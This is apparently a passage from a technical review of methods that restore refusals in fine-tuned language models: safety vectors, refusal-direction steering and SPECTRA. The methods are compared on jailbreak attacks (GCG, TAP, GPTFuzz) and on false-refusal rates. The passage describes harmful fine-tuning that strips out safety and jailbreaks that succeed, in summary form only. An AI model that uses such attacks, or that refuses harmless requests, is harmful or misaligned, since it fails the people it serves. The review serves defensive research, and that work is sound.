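LSSF worked well on Llama-3.1-8B, which RESTA had struggled with in this study. On the news-sorting model, LSSF raised refusals on AdvBench from 4% to 100% and lowered accuracy only from 86% to 85%. On the model trained to sort Yahoo questions, it also reached 100% refusals, and accuracy was 64%, compared with 25% for RESTA. On a model fully fine-tuned on 50,000 Chinese medical dialogues, LSSF raised refusals from 11% to 99%. BLEU, a measure of how closely the answers match reference answers, fell from 0.44 to 0.42 with LSSF and to 0.18 with RESTA. LSSF gave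 similarly high refusal rates on Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

The comparison puts RESTA at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues applied its safety vector at full strength, twice what Bhardwaj and colleagues had used, while LSSF had two settings for adjusting how much of the vector to add. LSSF's 100% refusal rate might also include some overshooting, since the aligned Llama model gave safe responses to only 87% of AdvBench requests in another of the study's tests. None of the tests measures false refusals, and the task of sorting news articles is unlikely to reveal them.

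Zhou and colleagues conclude that the safety subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general ability. Their best evidence comes from training Llama-3.1-8B further on a jailbreak dataset, which raised safe responses on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, from 68.3 to 20.0. When they added only the part of the weight change that lay in the safety subspace, safe responses still reached 98% and the BBH score was 68.5. The model's ability to follow detailed instructions showed the same pattern.

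This result doesn't establish that the part of the weights that carries safety can be isolated. The full update barely affected MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so it may mainly have changed how the model followed instructions or formatted its answers. The study also didn't test projecting the same update onto a random subspace of the same rank, which might avoid much of the damage simply by making the update smaller. Zhou and colleagues infer from the repair's success that the subspace is stable during fine-tuning, but they don't measure how far it moves. Their mathematical argument assumes that the component suppressing general ability has no effect on safety, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

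### Four experiments against a safety subspace

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind these methods more directly. The study used five pairs of base and aligned Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion weights each. For each weight matrix, the researchers subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and used singular value decomposition to find the leading output directions of the difference. If these directions carry safety, they should affect harmful training differently from useful training.

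In the first experiment, they fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. They kept only the part of each update that lay along the leading alignment directions. As controls, they kept the same number of directions chosen at random, either from the same difference or from a random matrix. They measured maths skill by accuracy on GSM8K and had GPT-4o-mini rate harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5.

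Neither kind of update was concentrated in the leading directions, since keeping half of the directions preserved about half of an update's squared size, however the researchers chose them. But the leading directions had a stronger effect on behaviour. The table, calculated from the paper's scores, shows how much of the effect of full fine-tuning remained with half of the directions kept. The "random" columns average the two controls. The maths figures for Qwen-2.5-7B are rough because its accuracy rose by only seven points.

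| Effect of fine-tuning that remained (%) | Maths, leading | Maths, random | Harmfulness, leading | Harmfulness, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52 | 41 | 56 | 44 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 57 | 43 | 69 | 39 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 27 | 49 | 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 7 | 44 | 25 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60 | 50 | 52 | 23 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. Any change along these directions has a large effect, whatever the training data. The table mostly supports this conclusion, but in three of the five models, the advantage of the leading directions over random ones was two to three times as large for harmfulness as for maths. The leading directions may therefore be somewhat more closely connected to safety than to maths, but they are far from exclusive to safety.

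In the second experiment, the researchers tried to remove the harmful part of a weight update. They trained on a dataset that was 80% maths and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update along the leading alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as quickly and lowered maths accuracy less. This is evidence against using the small asymmetry in the first experiment to build a useful filter.

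For the third experiment, they compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of *Q* and *R* are the leading directions of two updates, the overlap is:

overlap = ‖*Q*ᵀ*R*‖² / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 if one set lies entirely within the span of the other. Alignment training and harmful training push safety in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly if they share a safety subspace. In every model and layer, however, some other pair of updates overlapped more. Among useful, harmful and alignment updates, the useful and harmful ones overlapped most.

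One possible explanation is that those two updates had the same starting model and training settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. But the researchers also trained base models on safe answers themselves, with their own settings. In these models, the safety update overlapped most with the later maths update and much less with the harmful one, a difference that shared training settings can't easily explain.

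In the fourth experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues turned to activations. They ran 5,000 maths problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through the models and compared the subspaces that the activations occupied at the last generated token. The subspaces for the two harmful datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace for the maths problems.

The researchers ruled out several simple explanations for the weight results. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from learning in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. A Llama-3.2-1B model that they aligned with a different training method gave the same results. In the two Qwen models they checked, general knowledge stayed steady and false refusals on XSTest remained at 3% to 6%, so neither a general loss of ability nor blanket refusal explains the scores.

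### Why a repair can work without a separate subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the customer's update, whereas RESTA and LSSF add something to the model. A linear filter removes everything along a direction, so it works only if useful and harmful changes lie along different directions. An added vector can use the same directions as the customer's task, as long as it restores refusals overall and mostly preserves task performance.

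This is possible because every rank-one piece of a weight change has both an input and an output direction. Suppose one output direction makes a model more cautious. The safety vector could push along it when a request mentions explosives, and a medical customer's fine-tuning could push against it when a patient asks about a dose. Projecting out this output direction would remove both changes. But adding the safety vector could restore caution about explosives without affecting the answer about the dose, because the two changes respond to different inputs. This resembles the weight disentanglement that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues described in CLIP.

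The projections in Safe LoRA, SafeMERGE, LSSF and the filtering experiments multiply the weight change from the left, so they select only output directions. The overlap measure for weights does the same. Updates that look mixed on the output side could still be separate on the input side, which Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test.

LSSF's success as a repair is therefore compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. Those findings conflict only with Zhou and colleagues' explanation that the subspace is isolated from general ability, and even that conflict is indirect because the two studies examined different subspaces. LSSF's comes from activations on harmful requests, while Ponkshe and colleagues' come from differences between weights. A direct test would run the filtering experiments with LSSF's subspace and compare it with random subspaces of the same rank.

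Overlap between activation subspaces doesn't refute the refusal direction either. The overlap measure compares the directions that activations occupy, but not where each group lies along them. If a model had only two activations, and both varied independently within each group, harmful and harmless requests would occupy the same two-dimensional subspace, with an overlap of 1. The first activation could have the same average in both groups while the second averaged 3 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, giving a difference of means of (0, 2). If the second activation varied little around those averages, this direction would separate the groups almost perfectly.

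Cao and colleagues found a separation of that kind using frozen probes, which read the activations at the end of the request, before the answer began. Ponkshe and colleagues' main comparison used the last generated token instead. Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with activation steering. They accept that a direction can control refusal in a particular model, but reject the claim that it belongs to a stable subspace used only for safety.

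### Evidence from transplanted weights

Safety could also be concentrated in particular layers or components without having its own directions. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for such layers and components by copying parts of an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which then processes each token separately. The main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it was trained from. The researchers used 100 harmful requests that the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered.

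Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 of the 100 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored only 8. The researchers also tested 100 harmless requests that the aligned model had wrongly refused and the unaligned one had answered. The unaligned model refused 33 of them after receiving the MLP weights and 2 after receiving the attention weights. Because the requests were chosen this way, these aren't ordinary false-refusal rates, but they do show that the weights responsible for proper refusals also carry many of the improper ones.

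The effect of depth was less clear. When Zong and colleagues copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, but only 13, while the other groups restored between 4 and 11. Copying everything in the first half of the network, which includes layers 8 to 11, restored 24 refusals, while copying the second half restored 44. The pattern reversed in a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, where on one test set the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals and the second half restored none.

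The groups of layers also interacted. Six of the seven MLP groups together restored 64 refusals, but adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. That drop is small, but five of the six searches on the smaller test sets also found points where adding more aligned weights reduced refusals. SafeMERGE scores each layer separately, so it can't account for these interactions. A layer that looks unsafe on its own might be harmless, or even helpful, in combination with the others.

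### The results that still conflict

Separability may depend on how the safety training was done. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of safety updates with those of the model's existing weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 when the safety training used LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues built their safety subspaces from developers' alignment training and their own full fine-tuning, so a subspace made with LoRA might be easier to separate. But the comparison covers only the top eight directions by default, and in a matrix with thousands of dimensions, even random directions would rarely overlap with those eight. A low similarity shows that LoRA safety training mostly avoids the strongest existing directions, but later fine-tuning could still use the same directions as the safety update.

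Harmful changes don't seem to depend on particular directions. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning consistently succeeded even when confined to randomly chosen low-rank subspaces. Ma and colleagues' failure to repair the Alpaca merge also suggests this. A repair that blocks a few known directions could therefore miss most of the damage.

Some newer methods make weaker assumptions. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks the parts of an update that don't match the aligned-minus-base difference instead of deleting them. It describes that difference as only a proxy that may be mixed with other learning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites the evidence that safety and general learning are entangled, but still tries to separate them by changing how fine-tuning represents the weights.

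The results for IRR and the second filtering experiment disagree most sharply. Ponkshe and colleagues mixed maths with harmful examples from BeaverTails and found that no filter based on alignment directions could remove the harm selectively. Wu and colleagues also mixed maths with BeaverTails examples, but IRR made the model safer while reducing its maths performance less than RESTA did. In Wu and colleagues' tests on harmless fine-tuning, IRR's choice of weights also clearly beat a random choice, whereas filtering with alignment directions worked no better than filtering with random ones.

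Differences in method might explain this. IRR uses the sign of each change, which a projection ignores, and it measures importance on actual refusals. Wu and colleagues also used LoRA for the mixed dataset, while Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning. Running IRR on the fully fine-tuned models would show whether its selection method or the type of fine-tuning explains the different results.

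## How is a refusal direction put back into a fine-tuned model?

Adding a refusal direction to every input makes a model refuse almost everything. Methods for restoring the direction therefore differ mainly in how they decide which requests to push toward refusal and how strongly. Most began as ways to control or strengthen models that still refused. SPECTRA, the most selective method, targets models that a customer has already fine-tuned.

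### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of this difference vector to the model's activations while it continued other text. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made the old model GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of its outputs, compared with about 2% without it.

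For refusal, the method adds the refusal direction *r*:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

Here *h* is the activation at the layer where *r* was found, and α is the strength. Arditi and colleagues used α = 1 and made the change at every token. Since *r* is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, adding it with α = 1 moves the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. This helps explain why the model then refuses harmless requests, such as one about yoga.

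A smaller α makes the shift smaller, but the vector still moves harmful and harmless requests by the same distance, so it can't widen the gap between them that fine-tuning has narrowed. Turner and colleagues compare their vectors to bias terms, the constants that a network layer adds to its output whatever the input.

### CAST and its on-off switch

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch. Their method, CAST, adds a refusal vector *v* only if the activations pass a test:

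*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*h*)α*v*

*f*(*h*) = 1 if cos(*h*, proj(*h*)) > θ, and 0 otherwise

The projection, proj(*h*), is the part of the activation *h* that lies along a second vector, the condition vector. The cosine therefore measures how much of *h* lies along the condition vector, and θ is the threshold.

CAST builds the two vectors from different comparisons. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues paired ordinary instructions with either the start of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or the start of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"). This vector captures the difference between refusing and complying, whereas Arditi and colleagues' direction captures the difference between harmful and harmless requests. For the condition vector, Lee and colleagues compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions from Alpaca. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated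 the two groups, and for whether the model should refuse above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, the resulting rule was to refuse whenever the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 new harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 new harmless Alpaca instructions. Qwen 1.5 Chat's rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones.

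These tests are fairly easy for the switch, because the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the ones used to build it, and the harmful prompts covered the same categories. The frozen probes in Cao and colleagues' study also separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly when the sources were familiar, but they missed about half or more of the harmful requests from unfamiliar sources. Fine-tuning also shifts the activations, so a threshold chosen on the aligned model may be wrong for the compromised one.

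### ROSI and the rank-one weight change

CAST has to check and edit activations every time the model runs. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, instead wrote the direction into the weights once. Their method, ROSI ("rank-one safety injection"), changes every matrix that adds its output to the residual stream:

*W*′ = *W* + α*ŝw̄*ᵀ

Here *ŝ* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and *w̄* is the average of the rows of *W*. To see what the change does, multiply both sides by an input *x*:

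*W*′*x* = *Wx* + α(*w̄*ᵀ*x*)*ŝ*

Each row of *W* produces one number in the output *Wx*, so *w̄*ᵀ*x* is the average of those numbers. ROSI adds more of the refusal direction when this average is higher, and pushes away from refusal when it is negative. The average has no obvious link to harm. Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula by its effect on an average input, which it should push steadily toward refusal.

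ROSI works well on models that already refuse. Yi-6B-Chat's refusals on CATQA rose from 81.3% to 99.5%, while the share of Alpaca instructions it answered fell only from 99.6% to 97.7%. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, also refused more, but its answers to harmless instructions fell further, from 98.6% to 91.4%. Editing only the layer that supplied the direction gave modest gains. In the two models Abu Shairah and colleagues checked, refusals levelled off once they edited roughly 30% to 40% of the layers.

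ROSI did much worse as a repair. LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and applying ROSI afterwards raised it only to 85.5%, about a sixth of the loss. When Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI before the same fine-tuning, the refusal rate was still 98.6% afterwards. They suggest that a rank-one update can't fully restore safety once fine-tuning has disrupted it.

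Another possible reason is a poor direction. ROSI normally computes the direction on the model it edits, and a compromised model may not refuse consistently enough to give a good one. Abu Shairah and colleagues saw this in the Dolphin models, which had been trained to ignore safety. Applying ROSI directly to the 3-billion-weight Qwen version lowered refusals from 50.0% to 33.6%. When they instead computed the direction under a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, then removed the prompt, refusals rose to 86.0%.

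The direction needn't come from the model being repaired. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap their directions. On the WildJailbreak test, the 14B model's harmful compliance fell from 81.2% to 43.9% with its own direction and to 34.5% with the 32B model's. A random direction would be a useful control, because it's a little odd that a direction from a separately trained network works so well.

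### Steer2Edit and separate edits for each component

ROSI uses one strength throughout the network. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, choose a strength for each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part) and each MLP neuron. A component with weights *W*ᵢ receives this change:

Δ*W*ᵢ = λᵢ*v̂k̂*ᵢᵀ, where *k̂*ᵢ = *W*ᵢᵀ*v* / ‖*W*ᵢᵀ*v*‖

The vector *v* is a steering vector for refusal, computed from that layer's outputs, and *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1. For any input, the edit changes the component's output only along *v*, in proportion to the component's existing output along *v*. Sun and colleagues show that this choice of *k̂*ᵢ makes the edit track the component's existing behaviour as closely as possible.

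The strength λᵢ depends on how well the component's output for an average input, μᵢ, lines up with *v*:

*g*ᵢ = cos(*v*, *W*ᵢμᵢ)

λᵢ = sign(*g*ᵢ) × max(|*g*ᵢ| − ρκ, 0) / (ρ(1 − κ))

Raising ρ makes all the edits smaller, and κ controls how many components are left unedited. With ρ = 1 and κ = 0.2, a head with *g* = 0.6 gets an edit strength of 0.5, and a head with *g* = 0.1 gets none. A head with *g* = −0.4, which usually writes against refusal, gets −0.25, so the edit cancels part of the head's output.

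Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct with two kinds of jailbreak. They report a 17.2% advantage in safety over the best activation-steering method at equal scores on maths, code and common-sense questions. The best edits for safety were mostly to a small number of attention heads, whereas in the transplants by Zong and colleagues, MLP weights restored far more refusals than attention weights. These results seem to conflict, but Zong and colleagues tried to restore refusal in an unaligned model, while Steer2Edit strengthened refusal in models that still had it.

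### SPECTRA's update and what it can't do

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPECTRA ("spectral refusal alignment") for models that a customer has fine-tuned. The method edits the attention and MLP output matrices of one layer and requires only the refusal direction and some harmful prompts, with no training.

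For each matrix *W*, SPECTRA runs the fine-tuned model on harmful prompts and collects the inputs to *W* as the columns of a matrix *X*. A singular value decomposition of the outputs, *WX*, gives the directions along which they vary most. If the columns of *U* are the leading directions, the projection onto them is:

Π = *UU*ᵀ

LSSF builds its safety subspace in much the same way, but uses it to filter a safety vector. SPECTRA uses it to control how strongly each input activates the refusal direction:

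*W*′ = *W* + α*rr*ᵀΠ*W*

Chhabra and colleagues prove that this is a form of activation steering whose strength depends on the input. The proof takes one line. Let *h* = *Wx* be the old output for an input *x*. Then:

*W*′*x* = *Wx* + α*rr*ᵀΠ*Wx* = *h* + (α*r*ᵀΠ*h*)*r*

The quantity in brackets is a single number, which Chhabra and colleagues call β. SPECTRA therefore adds β*r* to the output, where β depends on how much of *h* lies in the harmful subspace and points along *r*.

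To see what the projection Π is for, suppose the output has two numbers, *r* is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 0.5. Outputs for harmful requests vary only in the first number, so Π sets the second to zero. A harmful request with output (5, 0) then gets β = 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5, while a harmless one with output (0.5, 4) gets only 0.15. Without Π, the harmless request would get 0.5 × (0.3 + 3.2) = 1.75, a stronger push than the harmful request gets.

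The update scales an existing signal, so it can't create a missing one. If the output for a harmful request has no component in the harmful subspace along *r*, then β is zero however large α is. Activation addition would still push the model toward refusing that request. SPECTRA assumes that fine-tuning weakens the signal without erasing it. The frozen-probe study offers some support for this, because the aligned model's refusal direction still partly separated the two groups. But for some requests, such as the one about scraping email addresses, the harmfulness score fell almost to zero. If their signal along *r* fell as far, amplification would do little to restore refusal.

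Because *r* appears twice in the update, replacing *r* with −*r* changes nothing. The update strengthens whatever the layer already writes along *r*, toward refusal or away from it. This could make the model less likely to refuse a harmful request whose signal has turned negative, but it could also keep it from refusing harmless requests. If the average signal is 3 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, multiplying both by 1.5 gives 4.5 and −1.5. The gap grows from 4 to 6, while adding a constant to both would leave it at 4. The spread within each group also grows, so the two groups don't necessarily become easier to tell apart.

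The method can change a model more than its small strengths suggest. The strength α never exceeded 0.1, but the formula uses *r* at its full length. If Π kept everything, the signal along *r* would grow by a factor of 1 + α‖*r*‖², which can be large even when α is small. Π also keeps a large subspace. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on medical or financial text, it keeps 2,096 of 4,096 directions, and for the legal model it keeps 3,096. The change to each matrix still has rank one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that harmless requests fall outside the subspace Π keeps, so that has to be measured.

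### Which direction to inject, and where

Du and colleagues found that the refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, so a repair could plausibly use either the old direction or the new one. The best layer for it can also change, as Chhabra and Khalili (2025) saw when they compressed models in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, left the direction at the same layer and token. Pruning, which sets many weights to zero, usually moved it, though the pruned models still had a single direction that controlled refusal.

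The layer, the token position or both had changed in all five fine-tuned models that Chhabra and colleagues studied. They compared the options on the medical Llama-2 model, where the best layer moved from 14 to 13. For this test, they left out Π and injected each direction into the full matrices.

The main attack was GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for a string of characters that stops the model from refusing a request when added to it. A second attack changes how the model picks each next word, and here it also leaves out the usual chat template.

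| Direction injected | Layer | GCG success (%) | Word-choice attack success (%) | Plain harmful requests answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 31 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Aligned model's | 13 | 4 | 10.8 | 0 |
| Aligned model's | 14 | 20 | 11.6 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model's | 13 | 25 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model's | 14 | 27 | 18.6 | 1 |
| Difference between the two | 13 | 4 | 13.6 | 3 |
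| Difference between the two | 14 | 18 | 14.4 | 1 |

SPECTRA uses the aligned model's direction at the fine-tuned model's layer because this combination worked best, cutting GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's own direction at that layer cut it only to 25%. This is consistent with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's result on Mistral, where erasing a direction computed after fine-tuning didn't reduce refusals at all.

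The comparison is a single test on one model, and some of the differences look suspicious. Moving the aligned model's direction by one layer raised GCG's success from 4% to 20%, a large change for neighbouring layers. The difference between the two directions also matched the best option on GCG, although it did worse on the other measures. The comparison covers only attacks and harmful requests, so it doesn't test whether Π is needed to protect harmless requests.

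### Where the signal gets lost

Chhabra and colleagues then looked for the source of the damage, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. At layer 13, the medical model separated the two groups less well than the aligned model did along every direction they tested. They also averaged *r*ᵀ*Wx* over the harmful prompts to measure how much the layer writes along each direction, and found that fine-tuning had reduced this by about a quarter.

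A layer can write less of the refusal direction because its own weights have changed or because it receives different inputs. Comparing the outputs of both versions of the layer's weights on the fine-tuned model's inputs separates these causes. At layer 13, almost none of the loss came from the weights, so it must have started in earlier layers. SPECTRA therefore compensates for a weaker signal from those layers without fixing the original fault.

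This fits the frozen-probe study fairly well. Layer 13 of Llama-2's 32 layers is about 40% of the way through, near the start of the range where models with weakened refusals diverged from the others in that study. It fits less well with Guo and colleagues, who placed the damage in the last layers.

The layer wrote about a quarter less along both directions, so that loss doesn't explain why the aligned model's direction works better. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the difference to the update's selectivity, which they measured by comparing the average size of *r*ᵀΠ*Wx* on harmful and harmless prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the update was strongly selective with the aligned model's direction but only weakly with the fine-tuned model's.

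This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it doesn't quite match the experiment. The selectivity measure includes Π, which the test of directions left out. The two directions also came from different token positions, the aligned model's from the last token and the fine-tuned model's from four tokens earlier, so the position may matter more than which model the direction came from. The medical Gemma model could help settle this, because both of its directions came from the last token.

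### Results on five fine-tuned models

The main tests used three public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and two of Gemma-2-9B. Besides GCG and the word-choice attack, Chhabra and colleagues used GPTFuzz and TAP, which generate jailbreak prompts without access to the weights. They also tested harmful requests from each model's field. For medicine they used an existing set. For law and finance they had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate candidates, then selected 201 law requests and 142 finance requests by hand. Each cell gives harmful compliance before and after SPECTRA.

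| Harmful compliance (%) | Llama-2, medical | Llama-2, law | Llama-2, finance | Gemma-2, medical | Gemma-2, finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 21 → 0 |
| Requests in the model's field | 28.78 → 11.56 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 8.45 → 7.05 | 20.0 → 5.44 | 71.83 → 7.04 |
| GCG | 31 → 6 | 66 → 43 | 62 → 47 | 36 → 0 | 66 → 1 |
| Word-choice attack | 18.4 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 23.2 | 29.0 → 29.0 | 9.4 → 5.6 | 49.2 → 16.0 |
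| GPTFuzz | 8.8 → 0 | 15.0 → 13.0 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 64.7 → 0 |
| TAP | 22 → 0 | 58 → 0 | 28 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 8 → 10 |

SPECTRA's most convincing repair was of the financial Gemma model, the only one that had clearly lost refusals on plain harmful requests. After the edit, the model answered none of these requests, down from 21%, and 7.04% of harmful requests about finance, down from 71.83%. The edit was also small, since the listed strength for the MLP matrix is 0.00, which leaves only a rank-one change to the attention output of a single layer.

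The three Llama-2 models already refused every plain harmful request before SPECTRA was applied, so their results mostly concern resistance to attacks. With SPECTRA, TAP attacks stopped working altogether, but GCG attacks still succeeded 43% of the time on the legal model and 47% on the financial one. On requests in its own field, the financial model improved by only two prompts out of 142.

The results also don't include scores for the original aligned models, so there is no way to tell how much of each weakness came from fine-tuning, or whether SPECTRA restored the original behaviour or made the models stricter than before.

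The fine-tuned models kept most of their knowledge. The two medical models' scores on medical questions didn't change, and the largest fall on a test in a model's own field was 2.2 points, on recognising hearsay. The financial Gemma model lost 5 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 3.5 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In longer conversations, the share of tasks where the financial Gemma model kept to earlier instructions fell from 29% to 13%, while the medical Gemma model's share rose from 10% to 24%. Both models started with low scores on that benchmark, so these changes may be noise.

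### False refusals compared

Chhabra and colleagues gave each model 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions before and after each repair and had Gemini 2.5 Pro count the refusals. The repairs included SafeMERGE, which merges selected layers with those of a safer model.

| Method | Average rise in false refusals (percentage points) | Range over the five models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation addition | 94.0 | 88.9 to 98.5 |
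| CAST | 61.9 | 55.8 to 65.9 |
| Steer2Edit | 20.1 | 17.4 to 22.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 15.0 | 11.2 to 19.1 |
| ROSI | 7.5 | 5.7 to 9.5 |
| SPECTRA | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

The figure for activation addition is expected from the formula, since the method applies the same full-strength push to harmless and harmful prompts. The figures for CAST and ROSI are more surprising. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, CAST raised false refusals on Alpaca by about 1 to 2 points, compared with 62 here. In Abu Shairah and colleagues' tests, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat answered slightly more Alpaca instructions after ROSI than before, whereas its three fine-tuned versions here refused 6.9 to 9.5 points more. Fine-tuning may well disrupt both methods, particularly CAST's threshold, but the settings could also be responsible. Chhabra and colleagues tuned SPECTRA's strength and rank for each model and list the values,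 but they don't list the settings they used for the other methods.

The comparison reports false refusals but not how many harmful requests each competing method refused on the same models, so a method could look bad because it strengthened refusal more. ROSI's 7.5 points might be a good or bad tradeoff, depending on how many refusals of harmful requests it added.

Alpaca is also an easy test for false refusals, because SPECTRA's refusal direction is computed by contrasting harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. A medical customer would worry more about harmless questions that a filter could flag as harmful, such as a nurse asking about the lethal dose of a common painkiller. XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard contain requests closer to that. A fairer comparison would tune every method until the models answered equally few harmful requests, then count false refusals on sets like these.

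## When does a weight change equal an activation change?

A safety vector changes a model's weights and a refusal direction changes its activations, but every weight change alters activations too. At a single layer, a steering vector has the same effect as a weight change if and only if the weight change shifts the layer's output by the same vector for every input. Most weight changes don't do this. This matters for refusals because a repair should shift activations more on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

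### One layer

A layer with weight matrix *W* turns an input *x* into *Wx*. Changing the weights by Δ*W* gives:

(*W* + Δ*W*)*x* = *Wx* + Δ*Wx*

A weight change Δ*W* moves the layer's output by Δ*Wx*, which depends on the input *x*. Adding a constant steering vector *v* gives *Wx* + *v*, which is the same as changing the layer's bias. The two changes are equal only if Δ*Wx* = *v* for every input the layer receives, so Δ*W* must map the difference between any two of those inputs to zero.

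Suppose the layer receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Δ*W* = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first number and keeps the second. The outputs shift by (2, 0) and (0, 1). The single vector that approximates these shifts with the smallest average squared error is their mean, (1, 0.5), which matches neither.

A rank-one change, Δ*W* = *uk*ᵀ, is closer to steering. It moves every output along *u*, by an amount *k*·*x* that depends on the input. With *u* = (0, 1) and *k* = (2, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce shifts of (0, 2) and (0, 1). A steering vector equal to the mean shift, (0, 1.5), has the right direction but the wrong length for both inputs. If *k* were (1, 1), both shifts would be (0, 1), and a steering vector could replace the weight change exactly for these inputs.

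Now suppose *u* is the refusal direction, the input (1, 0) is a harmful request and the input (0, 1) is a harmless one. With *k* = (2, 1), the weight change widens the gap between the two requests by 1, while the steering vector (0, 1.5) leaves it unchanged. SPECTRA, from Chhabra and colleagues, makes this kind of rank-one weight change. A safety vector usually has a higher rank, so it can also move different requests in different directions.

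### Weight changes that are nearly constant

Some weight changes come close to a steering vector even though their rank is high. If *x̄* is the average input, the shift splits into two parts:

Δ*Wx* = Δ*Wx̄* + Δ*W*(*x* − *x̄*)

The part with *x̄* is the same for every input. It dominates when Δ*W* responds mainly to what the inputs have in common.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found something like this in Gemma 3 12B. They trained rank-64 LoRA updates on a single layer for tasks such as choosing risky or safe options and learning which city a codename stands for. They then recorded the vector each update added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. For almost every pair of tokens, the cosine similarity between the added vectors had an absolute value close to 1, so each update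 used roughly one direction, although its rank allowed 64.

But cosine similarity ignores length and the absolute value ignores sign, so this result shows a shared direction, not a constant shift. Wang and colleagues also replaced the updates with constant vectors extracted from them. On a task about inferring a mathematical function, the constant vectors did about as well as LoRA in the early layers, but they gave more variable results and generalised less well.

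Narrow training data may encourage constant shifts in activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations before and after fine-tuning on narrow topics and found a consistent difference even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that difference to the activations made the model write text resembling the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect.

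RESTA and LSSF also use narrow training, making their unaligned copies from at most a few hundred harmful questions. Part of a safety vector may therefore shift activations toward refusal by the same amount on every request, including harmless ones. Comparing the shifts the vector causes on harmful and harmless requests would show how large that part is.

### The whole network

A safety vector changes many layers at once. Let δ be the safety vector multiplied by its strength, and let *h*(*x*; θ) be the activations at some layer for request *x*. If δ is small:

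*h*(*x*; θ + δ) ≈ *h*(*x*; θ) + *J*(*x*)δ

The matrix *J*(*x*) is the derivative of the activations with respect to the weights. Each entry is the rate at which one activation changes as one weight changes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *J*(*x*) would have 4,096 rows and about eight billion columns, but software can compute the product *J*(*x*)δ without writing out the matrix.

If *J̄* is the average of *J*(*x*) over a set of requests, the exact change in the activations is:

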